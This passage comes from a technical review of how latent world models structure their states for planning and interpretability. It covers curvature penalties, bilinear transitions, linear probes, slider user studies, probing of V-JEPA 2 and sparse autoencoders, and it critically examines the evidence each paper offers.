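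In *CausalDreamer*, Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026) divide the state into four blocks, according to whether the agent can control what a block represents and whether it affects the reward. They re-encode the output of a frozen image encoder, give the action only to the two controllable blocks, and predict the reward only from the two reward-relevant blocks. Then they fine-tune an existing world model to predict the new state.

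To test the division by reward, they rendered the same simulated episodes with two different backgrounds. In two tasks, 79% and 74% of the resulting change in the latent state fell in the blocks meant for reward-irrelevant information, compared with 44% and 46% in the corresponding parts of the original encoder's output. The division is therefore only partial, since about a quarter of an irrelevant change still reaches the blocks that predict reward.

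Jha and colleagues did not test whether the controllable blocks capture the effects of actions. The design doesn't guarantee that they do, because every block is computed from the whole frame and the fine-tuned world model can use the action to predict all four blocks. With random actions scored as 0 and an expert as 1, planning scores rose from 0.175 to 0.199 on familiar tasks and from 0.246 to 0.307 on altered versions of them. The gains on altered tasks came from those with a changed background or a changed object. The model with blocks did worse than the original in all three mazes with a new layout.

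## Smooth, straight and linear latent dynamics

Priors based on sparsity and actions can help determine which coordinate represents which factor. Other priors constrain only how the latent state moves as a whole, so that it takes short steps, keeps a steady direction, or follows a linear rule. Such motion should be easier to predict and may make planning easier, but it doesn't necessarily make the state's factors easier to read.

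### Keeping nearby moments close

Xia, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Cloning Deterministic Worlds*, tested what limits long rollouts in models meant to reproduce a fixed environment exactly. They gave one model the agent's true position and heading, and another a state that a variational autoencoder (VAE) encoded from images. The first predicted images with almost no error over long rollouts, while the second's errors grew quickly. Xia and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the geometry of the latent space. But the first model also had more information, because true coordinates distinguish the many places in a maze that look alike in a single image.

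Their Geometrically-Regularized World Model (GRWM) addresses both problems. Its encoder combines several recent frames, which helps to distinguish similar-looking places. Training also projects each latent state onto a sphere of radius 1, giving a point p, and adds two terms to the VAE's loss:

L_slow = average of ‖p − p′‖ over pairs from the same stretch of a trajectory

L_uniform = log of the average of e^(−2‖p − p′‖²) over pairs from different trajectories

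The slowness term pulls together the encodings of moments close in time, so a constant encoder would minimise it. The uniformity term prevents this collapse because it is 0 when all the points coincide and falls as they spread out.

The team tested GRWM on first-person images from two mazes and a fenced area in *Minecraft*. They trained a small neural network to predict the agent's position and orientation from the frozen latent states, with these mean squared errors:

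| Environment | Standard VAE | GRWM |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 maze | 0.082 | 0.031 |
| 9 × 9 maze | 0.106 | 0.058 |
| *Minecraft* | 0.137 | 0.081 |

Xia and colleagues describe the new states as more "linearly predictive" of the true ones, but a nonlinear probe can't establish that the relationship is linear. They also report a single error for the whole pose, so we can't tell whether position, orientation or both became easier to recover. Since a standard VAE doesn't combine frames, some of the improvement may come from the longer history rather than the two loss terms.

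They also grouped the latent states into 20 clusters of nearby points and coloured a map of each environment by cluster. GRWM's clusters mostly filled connected regions, such as a room or a corridor, while the VAE's were scattered across the map. GRWM's latent distances therefore reflect physical distances better than the VAE's, at least for position.

The team paired each encoder with three existing dynamics models and measured rollout errors in the predicted images, not in latent consistency. Error grew more slowly over 63 steps with GRWM in every pairing, but the size of the benefit varied. In the 9 × 9 maze, structural similarity between predicted and real frames rose from 0.60 to 0.75 for one dynamics model, but only from 0.845 to 0.852 and from 0.8367 to 0.8369 for the other two. In much longer rollouts, the VAE version got stuck showing walls of a single colour, apparently because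 it gave similar codes to distant walls that looked the same, while the GRWM version kept moving through the maze.

So GRWM predicts better and its states contain more accessible information about the pose, but these experiments did not involve planning. The two added terms also do not favour separate coordinates, because they depend only on distances between points, which rotation does not change.

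### Straightening the path

Slowness limits how far the state moves but not how often it changes direction. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, penalise changes of direction. If vₜ = zₜ₊₁ − zₜ is the movement from one latent state to the next, their curvature penalty is

L_curv = 1 − (vₜ · vₜ₊₁) / (‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₊₁‖)

The penalty is 0 if two successive movements point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles, and 2 if the second reverses the first. Training adds λ times this penalty to the prediction loss.

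Straightening latent trajectories is meant to make straight-line distance a better guide for planning. If the route to a goal curves through latent space, an agent may be getting closer to the goal while the latent distance grows. In simulated mazes, straightening made the latent distance to a target closely match the number of steps needed to reach it, even though the training data contained inefficient routes.

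Wang, Bounou and colleagues also prove a result for linear latent dynamics:

zₜ₊₁ = Azₜ + Baₜ

If A is the identity matrix I, an action moves the state by the same amount everywhere, which is also the kind of transition that PLSM favours. Let ε = ‖A − I‖ measure the departure from this case. A planner that follows the gradient of the squared distance to the goal converges slowly if this cost curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. The ratio between the sharpest and the gentlest curvature, called the condition number, is at most

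κ(B)² × ((1 + ε) / (1 − ε))^(2(K − 1))

where K is the number of steps and κ(B) measures how unequal the effects of different actions are. With κ(B) = 1 and five steps, the bound is about 5 for ε = 0.1 and 6,561 for ε = 0.5. The theorem covers only directions that the actions can reach, and it doesn't extend to nonlinear transitions.

In one experiment, the team trained a small network on top of a frozen image encoder and planned by gradient descent without replanning. Straightening raised success from 44.0% to 94.0% in a U-shaped maze and from 70.0% to 77.3% on PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block. But when the model compressed each image into a single vector, success on PushT stayed at 2.0%.

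They also tried two penalties closer to GRWM's. One was on the squared length of each latent movement, and the other was a contrastive loss that pulled neighbouring frames together and pushed distant ones apart. Neither improved planning on PushT, so the benefits of smoothness for prediction may not carry over to planning.

The researchers trained a decoder to reconstruct the images from the states, and it did so well. This shows that the states kept the content of the scene, but it doesn't show that individual factors were easy to read.

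Straightness gives little reason to expect separate factors, because a straight path stays straight under any invertible linear map. An agent walking in a steady direction has an equally straight path in the codes (x, y) and (x + y, x − y). For a heading, the straightness penalty even discourages a readable code. When an agent turns on the spot in steps of 36°, its code (cos θ, sin θ) moves around a circle, and each pair of successive steps incurs a penalty of 1 − cos 36° = 0.19. Any closed loop incurs some penalty, because a path that returns to its starting point and direction must bend by at least 360° in total.

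### When straightening weakens the effect of actions

*How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (Zhu, Li and Zhu, 2026) added the same penalty to LeWM at ten strengths. The table gives the percentage success rates for some of these strengths, averaged over three training runs. In TwoRoom, an agent must cross between two rooms through a gap in the wall, and in Cube, a robot arm must move a cube.

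| Penalty weight λ | TwoRoom | PushT | Reacher | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 94.7 | 82.3 | 76.7 |
| 0.005 | 90.7 | 93.3 | 88.0 | 77.3 |
| 0.1 | 96.7 | 54.7 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| 0.5 | 99.0 | 20.7 | 84.3 | 87.3 |

The strongest penalty was the best setting on Cube and tied for best on TwoRoom, but it ruined planning on PushT. The evidence for a benefit on Reacher is weak because the best result is one of ten, the other nine range from 80.3% to 86.0% with no clear trend, and training runs typically differed by about three percentage points.

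Straightening can make actions harder to tell apart. Suppose an agent steps east and then north. In the code (x, y), the two movements are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the curvature penalty is 1. Shrinking the latent space by half along the north-west to south-east diagonal brings the two movements closer in direction and cuts the penalty to 0.4. Collapsing the space completely along that diagonal leaves only x + y, so both steps have the same effect and the penalty is zero. LeWM's Gaussian term counteracts this flattening, but the curvature penalty still favors making the effects of different actions alike.

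Zhu and colleagues measured how much the predicted next state changes when the action changes slightly. This sensitivity generally fell on all four tasks as the penalty grew. At λ = 0.5, the average squared response was 39% lower in TwoRoom and 83% lower on Cube, yet planning improved on both. On PushT at λ = 0.1, it was 52% lower and planning got worse. Reduced sensitivity alone therefore can't explain the results.

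A planner compares the predicted states at the end of a rollout with the goal, so different actions must still produce different predictions by then. Zhu and colleagues split this response to actions into a part along the direction to the goal, which changes the predicted distance, and a part perpendicular to it. A stronger penalty usually shrank the total response but left a larger share of it along the goal direction. In TwoRoom and on Cube, enough remained for the planner to rank its candidate plans. On PushT at λ = 0.1, the response along the goal direction shrank even though its share grew, so different plans would have had more similar predicted distances.

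The team also changed the sensitivity of trained models directly. They fitted a linear approximation to each model's transition and rescaled only the differences between actions that the approximation did not capture. Removing these differences lowered average success in all nine settings, which is evidence that the planner relies on them. Removing them also changed the model's prediction error, but differences in success persisted when the team compared settings with similar errors.

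Wang, Bounou and colleagues had found that the penalty, with the same weight of 0.1, raised success with replanning on PushT from 70.7% to 91.3% for an encoder they trained from scratch. But they applied it to the output of an additional learned layer, not directly to the states used for prediction, and they used a different planner and a different method of preventing collapse. Their model also had more room for improvement. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) notes that LeWM's paths on PushT become straighter during training even without the penalty, and finds clearer planning gains from the penalty on Cube and TwoRoom.

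Straighter paths are also not a sign of a better planner across different models. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026), LeWM had the straightest average paths on Cube but a lower success rate.

### Linear and bilinear transitions

Instead of encouraging simple motion with a penalty, a designer can restrict the form of the transition. Koopman theory, named after the mathematician Bernard Koopman, shows that even a nonlinear system can follow a linear rule if one describes it with suitable coordinates. Take two factors that change as follows:

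s₁′ = 0.9 s₁

s₂′ = 0.5 s₂ + s₁²

The squared term makes the second rule nonlinear. The next value of s₁² is 0.81 s₁², so if we add s₁² as a third coordinate, a single matrix can update (s₁, s₂, s₁²). The factors remain easy to read, but the extra coordinate repeats information about s₁. Other systems may need infinitely many coordinates before their updates become linear.

A linear rule doesn't determine which coordinates the model uses. If z′ = Kz and P is any invertible matrix, the mixed state w = Pz follows w′ = PKP⁻¹w, which is also linear. Finding combinations of coordinates that evolve independently doesn't always recover the factors either. For a weight bouncing on a spring, those combinations mix position with velocity.

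Actions complicate matters because their effects often depend on the state. Adding a term Baₜ, as in the straightening theorem, gives each action the same effect everywhere, which doesn't suit an agent whose forward step depends on its heading. A bilinear transition lets the action multiply the state:

zₜ₊₁ = Azₜ + M(zₜ)aₜ, where M(z) = B + z₁C₁ + … + z_d C_d

The grid agent fits this form exactly on an open floor. Write c for cos θ and s for sin θ, and let f be 1 for a forward step, l be 1 for a left turn, and both be 0 otherwise. The separated code then follows

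x′ = x + fc and y′ = y + fs

c′ = c − l(c + s) and s′ = s + l(c − s)

But the mixed code, which gives the agent's position relative to its heading, is bilinear too. Its position coordinates a and b follow

a′ = a + f + l(b − a) and b′ = b − l(a + b)

and its heading coordinates follow the same rules as before. A bilinear transition therefore can't decide between the two codes, even though the map between them is nonlinear.

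Pariente, Boero and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear World Models*, combine a transition of this type with LeWM's image encoder. They normalise M(z) so that different actions always have distinguishable effects, which means that the dynamics are no longer strictly bilinear. The normalisation makes it possible to recover the action from two successive states:

aₜ = M(zₜ)⁺ (zₜ₊₁ − Azₜ)

Here M⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which serves as an inverse for a matrix that isn't square. Training penalises errors in the recovered action as well as in the predicted state, which discourages collapse.

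They also prove that a bilinear description exists for systems that respond linearly to the action in each state, provided that different actions have independent effects. The proof is for continuous time, and the description may need infinitely many coordinates, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the model's 192 coordinates are enough.

In planning tests, the model succeeded in 100% of episodes in TwoRoom, 99% in Cube, 90% in PushT and 75% in Reacher, matching or beating LeWM and another recent model. Planning took 0.7–3.1 seconds per episode, compared with up to 7–32 minutes for the other models. Part of the speedup comes from a planner that uses derivatives of the predicted final state, but the other models were not both as fast and as successful with that planner.

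### What the principal-component plots show

The evidence that these states are also easier to interpret is a set of plots of their principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the states vary most. In TwoRoom, the first component follows the agent's horizontal position and the second its vertical position. On the other tasks, leading components form circles that match the sine and cosine of selected angles. Most of the variance lies in about as many components as the action has dimensions.

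These plots suggest that the state encodes the chosen factors simply and that those factors account for much of its variance. A successful linear probe would show less, because it can have a high R² even if the factor carries only a small share of the latent variance, as *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out. A factor missing from the leading components may therefore still be easy to read with a probe.

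The plots don't show that the factors occupy separate coordinates. Suppose a state contains uncorrelated positions x and y with variances of 2 and 1, and we rotate the state by any angle. Principal component analysis undoes the rotation and recovers x and y, so a separated code and a thoroughly mixed one produce the same plot. If the variances were equal, any other pair of perpendicular directions would be as valid a result as x and y.

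Pariente and colleagues also chose which variables to plot. On PushT, for example, the plots match an angle to the leading components but don't show how well the block's position can be read. Testing whether the bilinear form improves readability would require a modularity score and the R² for predicting each factor from the latent, for both this model and LeWM.

### Hyperbolic latent space

The priors so far assume ordinary flat space. In hyperbolic space, the room available grows exponentially with distance from the centre, which suits branching structures such as a task that divides into subtasks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GeoWorld*, place the output s of a pretrained video encoder in a ball that represents such a space:

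s_H = tanh(√c ‖s‖) × s / (√c ‖s‖)

The constant c sets how strongly the space curves. With c = 1, the ball has radius 1. The hyperbolic distance from the centre to radius 0.50 is then 1.10, while the distance straight outwards from radius 0.90 to 0.99 is 2.35.

GeoWorld learns to predict states and plan with this distance. It builds on V-JEPA 2, and on two collections of instructional videos its success rate was about 3% higher than that model's for three-step plans and about 2% higher for four-step plans. A further training stage adds a penalty for violating the triangle inequality. Hyperbolic distance always satisfies this inequality, so the penalty as the paper defines it is always zero and can't have contributed to the gain.

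Zhang, Li and colleagues measured exact success, the accuracy of individual actions, and the overlap between predicted and correct actions. These measures assess planning, not readability. The mapping changes only the length of each latent vector, so it doesn't separate factors that the encoder has mixed. *ProWorld* (2026) also uses a hyperbolic space, to represent progress towards a goal.

### Better planning with the same probe scores

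Planning can improve without any change in readability because a linear probe and a distance-based planner depend on different properties of the state. Stretching (x, y) into (x, 10y) leaves every linear probe's R² unchanged, since the probe can rescale its weights. But the planner would now choose a plan that ends two squares east of the goal over one that ends one square north, because the latent distances are 2 and 10, even though the second plan ends closer to the goal in the real world. Rotating the state changes neither the probe's R² nor the planner's choice.

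*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested this distinction by adding two training objectives to LeWM. One trains a small network to recover the action from two successive latent states, as in *Bilinear World Models*. The other trains a network to predict the demonstrated action from the current state and a later state treated as the goal. Planning uses neither network, only the latent distance to the goal.

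To measure how well that distance ranks plans, the researchers drew 64 random action sequences for each of 30 pairs of start and goal. They then calculated the rank correlation between the latent distances and the true distances in the simulator. The table shows results on PushT after one pass through the training data, with R² for linear probes of the latent states:

| Training objective | Success | Rank correlation | R², true state | R², action |
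|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 49.3% | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| LeWM and action recovery | 64.0% | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| LeWM, action recovery and goal-based action | 92.7% | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Success rose by 43 percentage points across the three models, while their probe scores barely changed.

Better ranking explains only part of the gain. The last two models have nearly the same rank correlation, but their success rates differ by almost 29 points. Among the best plans at the end of the planner's search, the correlation was close to zero for every model. The added objectives also raised the rank correlation between the size of an action and the size of the latent movement from −0.03 to 0.43. On this task, planning improved when latent movements reflected actions more strongly. Zhu and colleagues found that planning deteriorated when a strong curvature penalty made latent movements less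 sensitive to actions.

Each row comes from a single training run, so the exact differences could change with another random seed. The advantage on PushT was also much smaller with more training. After ten passes, the model with both objectives succeeded in 98.7% of episodes, compared with 96% for LeWM.

In *D-JEPA*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found that the plan with the smallest predicted distance to the goal can turn out worse than another available plan. They train their model on the outcomes of executed plans to correct the ranking.

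The weaker planner can also get better probe scores. In TwoRoom, Maes and colleagues found that LeWM planned worse than PLDM, an earlier latent world model, but matched or beat it on every probe measure. Different probes may disagree too. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) adds a training target that made position in TwoRoom harder to read with a linear probe but easier to read with a small neural network.

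## Whether people and analysis tools can read the factors

A probe's score measures how much of a factor the probe recovers, but not how hard the factor is to read. Researchers can measure that difficulty by how large a probe has to be, how many labelled examples it needs, how many coordinates someone has to inspect, or how well a person can use the coordinates to predict or change a model's output.

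Suppose a state is as wide as LeWM's, with 192 independent coordinates, and one coordinate equals a factor apart from scale and offset. If there is no noise, a reader who doesn't know which coordinate it is can find it with three labelled examples by trying each coordinate in turn. A straight line fits two examples for every coordinate, but it fits the third only for the right one. Ordinary linear regression on all the coordinates needs 193 examples, one for each weight and one for the offset. Rotating the state doesn't change that number, but no single coordinate then matches the factor.

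| Measure | Separated state | Rotated state |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest adequate probe | One weight and an offset | 192 weights and an offset |
| Labelled examples, without noise | 3 | 193 |
| Coordinates to inspect | 1 | 192 |

So separating the factors reduces the number of labels needed only when the reader looks for a few coordinates. This is also why DSReg helped modules limited to one or two inputs. The table doesn't measure how well a person would read the factors.

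### A user study with sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested people directly. Participants saw a target image beside one that the model generated from its current coordinates. They moved a slider for each coordinate to make the two images agree by at least 90%, and could skip the puzzle after 30 seconds.

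The first study used two datasets with known factors: dSprites, whose shapes vary in form, size, rotation and position, and Sinelines, whose curves each add a sine wave to a straight line. For each dataset, the researchers compared a plain autoencoder, a VAE and a "ground-truth" model whose sliders controlled the true factors. All had five coordinates. Fifteen people recruited online tried five puzzles with each model:

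| Dataset and model | DCI modularity | MIG | Puzzles solved | Difficulty, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites, VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines, autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines, VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

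People did better with more disentangled models, but they found one of the two VAEs much harder than the other even though both have the same modularity score. Comments from a three-person pilot suggest why. On Sinelines, the VAE had one slider for the line's slope and another for its height. On dSprites, two sliders moved the object diagonally, like the code (x + y, x − y), which confused the participant.

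The study also included a more conventional test, in which people saw fixed examples and judged whether a hidden coordinate was low, medium or high. On Sinelines, this test wrongly ranked the autoencoder (81% correct) above the ground truth (65%). This was partly because a wave with a phase near 0° looks the same as one with a phase near 360°, so people could not tell "low" from "high".

A second study recruited 105 people and used handwritten digits, which have no agreed list of factors. With five coordinates, participants solved 38% of the puzzles using an autoencoder, 62% using a model that favours independent coordinates, and 73% using one that also had a labelled control for the digit. With ten coordinates, they solved 35% using the autoencoder and 71% using the labelled model. The true gap at ten coordinates is probably wider, because Ross and colleagues left out people who solved no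 puzzles. That rule and other exclusions removed 58% of participants using the autoencoder, compared with 12% of those using the labelled model.

The models in these comparisons also differ in which images they can produce. A cleaner test of separation would keep the ground-truth model and rotate its five inputs, so that only the meaning of the sliders changed. Success also doesn't always require understanding, because participants who couldn't make sense of a model often just moved each slider until the match improved.

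No one seems to have published a user study of a latent state with learned dynamics yet. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) reports three studies with 21 to 23 people each, but on representations of single images. *Interactive Disentanglement* (2021) used simulated users. *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025) measured interpretability without people, using feature attribution, which calculates how much each input contributes to an output.

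The slider test is hard to apply to world models. It needs a decoder, and *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out that JEPA models deliberately have none. Researchers can train one afterwards, but participants' success would then depend partly on the decoder. The size of the state is another obstacle, since Ross and colleagues suspect that 100 coordinates may exceed human working memory. With a smaller state, a participant could set the sliders once and try to match a target movement instead of a target image, which would test whether people can find velocities as well as positions.

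### Reading motion from V-JEPA 2

For large models, researchers rely on probes. V-JEPA 2 learns to predict representations of hidden parts of a video, and its training doesn't reward separating the factors. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues probed each layer of its encoder in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026). They didn't study a transition model that takes actions as input.

To measure how a model represents motion, one study used 392 short rendered videos of a single ball, with eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting points. Linear probes could read speed from the earliest layers, but direction only from about a third of the way through the network. At the same depth, other probes began to distinguish physically possible videos from impossible ones, in which an object might vanish or change shape. Their accuracy rose sharply from about 50% to 85–95%, peaked in the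 middle layers and then declined. Probing only the final layer would therefore underestimate what the model represents.

Linear probes work less well on more complicated videos. In *What, Where, and How*, Musa, Forghani and colleagues (2026) used them on V-JEPA 2 and another video model. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%. The probes scored above 90% on camera movements but stayed near 50% on IntPhys 2, a more varied set of possible and impossible videos. The ability that Joseph and colleagues located may therefore be specific to simpler scenes.

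### How many directions hold one factor?

Joseph and colleagues also estimated how many directions in the activations carry the ball's direction of motion, θ:

1. Train a linear probe to predict cos θ and sin θ from a layer's activations.
2. Remove the directions that this probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until the probes fail.

They report that reading θ from V-JEPA 2, which has 1,024 activations per layer, takes roughly 40–50 features where θ first becomes readable and up to 80 near the output. They conclude that, unlike a physics engine, V-JEPA 2 doesn't store motion in a few compact variables.

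However, this procedure can count more directions than are needed to represent a factor. Suppose two activations are s and s + n, where s is the factor and n is unrelated noise with the same variance. Raising s by 1 always moves the activations in the direction (1, 1). The best probe reads only the first activation, but after that activation is removed, the second still predicts s with an R² of 0.5, so the procedure counts two directions. Removing (1, 1) instead leaves only n, so removing one direction is enough.

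However many activations there are, their covariances with cos θ and sin θ define at most two directions. Once those two are removed, no linear probe can beat guessing the mean on the same data. The high count is therefore evidence that many different probes can read θ, which is useful for a monitor, but it doesn't show that θ occupies dozens of dimensions.

The steering experiment is open to a similar objection. Joseph and colleagues changed the activations so that 20 successive probes would all read 90°, then applied a separate probe trained on other videos. The average distance of that probe's readings from 90° fell from 82.9° to 11.9°. Using only one to five probes left the average above 50°. But the changes followed the probes' own directions, which may differ from the directions in which the activations move as θ changes. The researchers also tried steering with a circle formed by direction-selective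 neurons, which failed. A more direct test would add the difference between the average activations for two directions of motion. The experiment also doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 uses θ, because it measured another probe's reading rather than the model's own prediction.

Another experiment interfered with attention, the mechanism that lets each part of the video draw on other parts. In the layers where θ becomes readable, the researchers blocked attention between parts close together in space, in time or in both:

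| Attention blocked | R², activations to direction | Possible or impossible | Image classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Nearby in space | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Nearby in time | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Nearby in both, over shorter ranges | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Joseph and colleagues infer that reading direction and judging physical possibility share a mechanism. Both depend on local attention, while classifying still images hardly does. But the shared part may be small, because the intervention in the third row reduces the physical judgement almost to chance and leaves direction mostly readable, whereas the one in the last row hurts direction far more. The two sets of probes also use directions that overlap no more than random ones would.

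Some separation arises without special training. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) measured how V-JEPA 2's final layer responds to physical changes and to changes in appearance such as hue. About 6% of the squared response to a physical change fell within four directions associated with appearance, compared with an expected 0.28% for four random directions. The overlap is small, but a monitor for physical events could still react slightly to a change in colour.

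### Sparse autoencoders and new combinations

Unlike probes, which need labels for a factor that someone has already thought of, sparse autoencoders look for factors without labels. They encode each activation vector as a longer list of feature values, most of them zero, and then rebuild the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, one per feature. These directions form a dictionary. If every feature stood for one factor, a person could read a mixed state by checking the few active features.

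Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested linear probes and sparse autoencoders on factor combinations that were missing from the training data. Their artificial activations have fewer coordinates than factors, which is called superposition. The activations can still represent the factors because only a few are active at once.

A small example shows how a probe can fail. Suppose a room has three lamps with brightnesses s₁, s₂ and s₃ between 0 and 1, and at most two are lit at a time. A model stores them in two coordinates:

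y₁ = s₁ − s₃

y₂ = s₂ − s₃

The probe has to detect whether s₁ is above 0.5. If its training data contain only lamps 1 and 2 lit together and lamps 2 and 3 lit together, the rule y₁ > 0.5 is always right on those data. But when lamps 1 and 3 are lit, with s₁ = 0.9 and s₃ = 0.7, y₁ is 0.2, so the probe misses the bright first lamp. If both brightnesses are uniformly distributed, the probe misses three-quarters of the cases where lamps 1 and 3 are lit and s₁ is above 0.5.

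The information is still there. The state is (0.2, −0.7), and the only way to produce it with at most two lamps is s₁ = 0.9 and s₃ = 0.7. Sparse coding finds such explanations by searching afresh for each input:

minimise over h: ½‖y − Wh‖² + λ Σ|hⱼ|

The columns of W are the dictionary's directions, h lists the features, and λ sets the penalty for using them. A sparse autoencoder replaces this search with a single pass through a trained encoder, which is faster but may work only for combinations of features that appeared in its training data.

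Given the true dictionary, the search predicted labels for new combinations with about 97% accuracy, even with 10,000 factors. With a learned dictionary, it reached 92% with up to 500 factors, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but it fell behind the probe when there were more factors. Sparse autoencoders offered no consistent advantage over probes at any size. Replacing their encoder with the search didn't help much, because many of the directions in their dictionaries were wrong, and more data didn't fix the autoencoders either. The main obstacle is therefore learning the right dictionary, which neither method could do at scale.

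Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried the methods on the language model Gemma-2-2B. Average accuracy over eight text-classification tasks was 95.8% for sparse coding, 95.6% for a linear probe and 94.6% for a sparse autoencoder. None of these tasks involved new combinations of concepts, because no public natural-language benchmark holds out known combinations.

A small world model like LeWM may not have superposition, since it has far more coordinates than factors. If its state is a reversible linear mix of the factors, one linear probe works for every combination of factor values, but the probe's training data must be varied enough for training to find it. The data must be varied even if each factor has its own coordinate, because a probe can still read one factor in place of another that is correlated with it.

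Nonlinear mixing can also make a probe fail on combinations of factors missing from its training data. In the grid agent's mixed code, a linear probe for x trained only on agents facing east learns to read the coordinate a, and then fails on agents facing north. Researchers can detect such failures by leaving some combinations of position and heading out of the training data and testing the probe on them.

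### Fixing the meaning of coordinates in training

Designers can avoid some of this searching by assigning physical meanings to coordinates during training. Preventing collapse alone doesn't give coordinates these meanings. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* trained LeWM on a task with two balls, only one of which the agent controls. Distances between latent states had a correlation of 0.40 with distances between the uncontrolled ball's positions, but almost no correlation with those for the controlled ball, although planning requires both.

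A mild remedy is to add a training term that predicts measured quantities. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) predicts a robot's joint angles and their changes, and reports better results in probing, planning and policy learning than other latent world models. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* likewise aligns pairs of successive latent states with measured physical states. For time series, *Phys-JEPA* (2026) supervises one part of the latent state with observed physical variables and leaves the rest free. Robots already record their joint angles, so these labels take little extra effort to collect, but joint sensors don't measure the positions of other objects, such as a cup on the table.

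Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, define the goal formally. They require a map v from latent states to physical states such that

v(f(z)) = T(v(z))

where f is the model's transition and T the true one. This resembles the first condition of faithfulness, except that the map runs from latent states to physical ones. It too allows a thoroughly mixed state, because v may be as complicated as necessary.

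Their four principles are to divide the latent space into separate branches for different purposes, make the representation respond in known ways to changes such as a shift or a change in brightness, use every available kind of label, and use separate decoders for different parts of the image. In two simulated tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the first three principles lowered the error in predicted physical states, though the second had less effect on Cart Pole.

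Separate decoders used 28% fewer parameters on Cart Pole and 78% fewer on Lunar Lander, which should make them easier to verify. But the squared error of the images rose from 0.029 to 0.052 on Cart Pole and from 0.188 to 0.306 on Lunar Lander. Peper and colleagues call the quality comparable, which is hard to accept for Lunar Lander. The separate decoders also received the exact physical state as input, while the single decoder received a learned one.

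### Weak labels and known equations

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024), in *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, add equations to the labels. Their most accurate version trains in three stages:

1. An image autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct the camera images, using a codebook of 512 vectors. The researchers then freeze its encoder.
2. A second network learns to turn the compressed image into physical quantities such as position and angle.
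3. A transition with the known form of the equations of motion learns between 4 and 10 unknown constants, such as masses and lengths.

The researchers deliberately make the labels imprecise. For each quantity, they take an interval up to 10% as wide as the quantity's full range, shift its centre randomly by up to half its width, and train on the average of 50 values drawn from it. If the shifts are independent from one moment to the next, the errors average out to zero, and a network with enough examples can learn the true values. A constant error, such as a sensor that always reads 5% too high, would be a harder test because it would not average out.

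Each of the three environments had 60,000 trajectories of at least 50 steps, or at least three million labelled moments. Over 30-step rollouts, the versions with equations predicted physical states more accurately than purely learned models such as a transformer. Mao and colleagues haven't yet tested what happens when the equations are wrong or conditions change.

They also report that the model recovered the true constants in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The images alone can't have determined all of the learnable constants in Cart Pole, which include the masses of the cart and pole and the strength of the push. Doubling all three leaves every movement unchanged, so the images determine only their ratios, just as the coin tosses described earlier determine only μ/σ. The correct absolute values must have come from somewhere else, such as the starting values or a constant held fixed.

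Models with physical structure may also lose some visual detail. Mao and colleagues gave the reconstructed images to an existing controller and checked how often it chose the right action. On Lunar Lander, the controller chose correctly 91.5% of the time for the three-stage version with exact labels and 84.5% with the least precise labels. A version that trains one encoder for images and physical quantities together scored slightly higher, at 93.0% and 87.1%.

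### Separate coordinates or a better reader?

The second stage of Mao and colleagues' most accurate version works as a flexible probe on a frozen state that mixes the factors together. Its success suggests that when labels are plentiful, a good probe can provide much of the benefit of separate coordinates. The results for V-JEPA 2 also support this. Using a few hundred videos, a linear probe recovered a ball's direction almost perfectly without any special training of the model.

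When labels are scarce, separate coordinates are easier to read, as the comparison of three examples with 193 shows, provided that the reader looks for a single coordinate. They also help when nobody has listed the factors, because a person can vary one coordinate at a time and discover that it controls size, whereas a probe can only find a factor someone has named. Sparse autoencoders should be able to find unnamed factors, but their dictionaries are not yet reliable enough to replace a state that is already separated.

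A designer can use labelled examples to find the direction in which a factor moves the state, then give people a slider that moves the state in that direction, even if this changes all 192 coordinates at once. A user study could compare three sets of sliders: those that each control one coordinate of a separated state, those that each control one coordinate of a rotated copy, and those built for the rotated copy from labelled examples. If people did equally well with the first and third sets, separating the coordinates during training would matter only for factors without labels.
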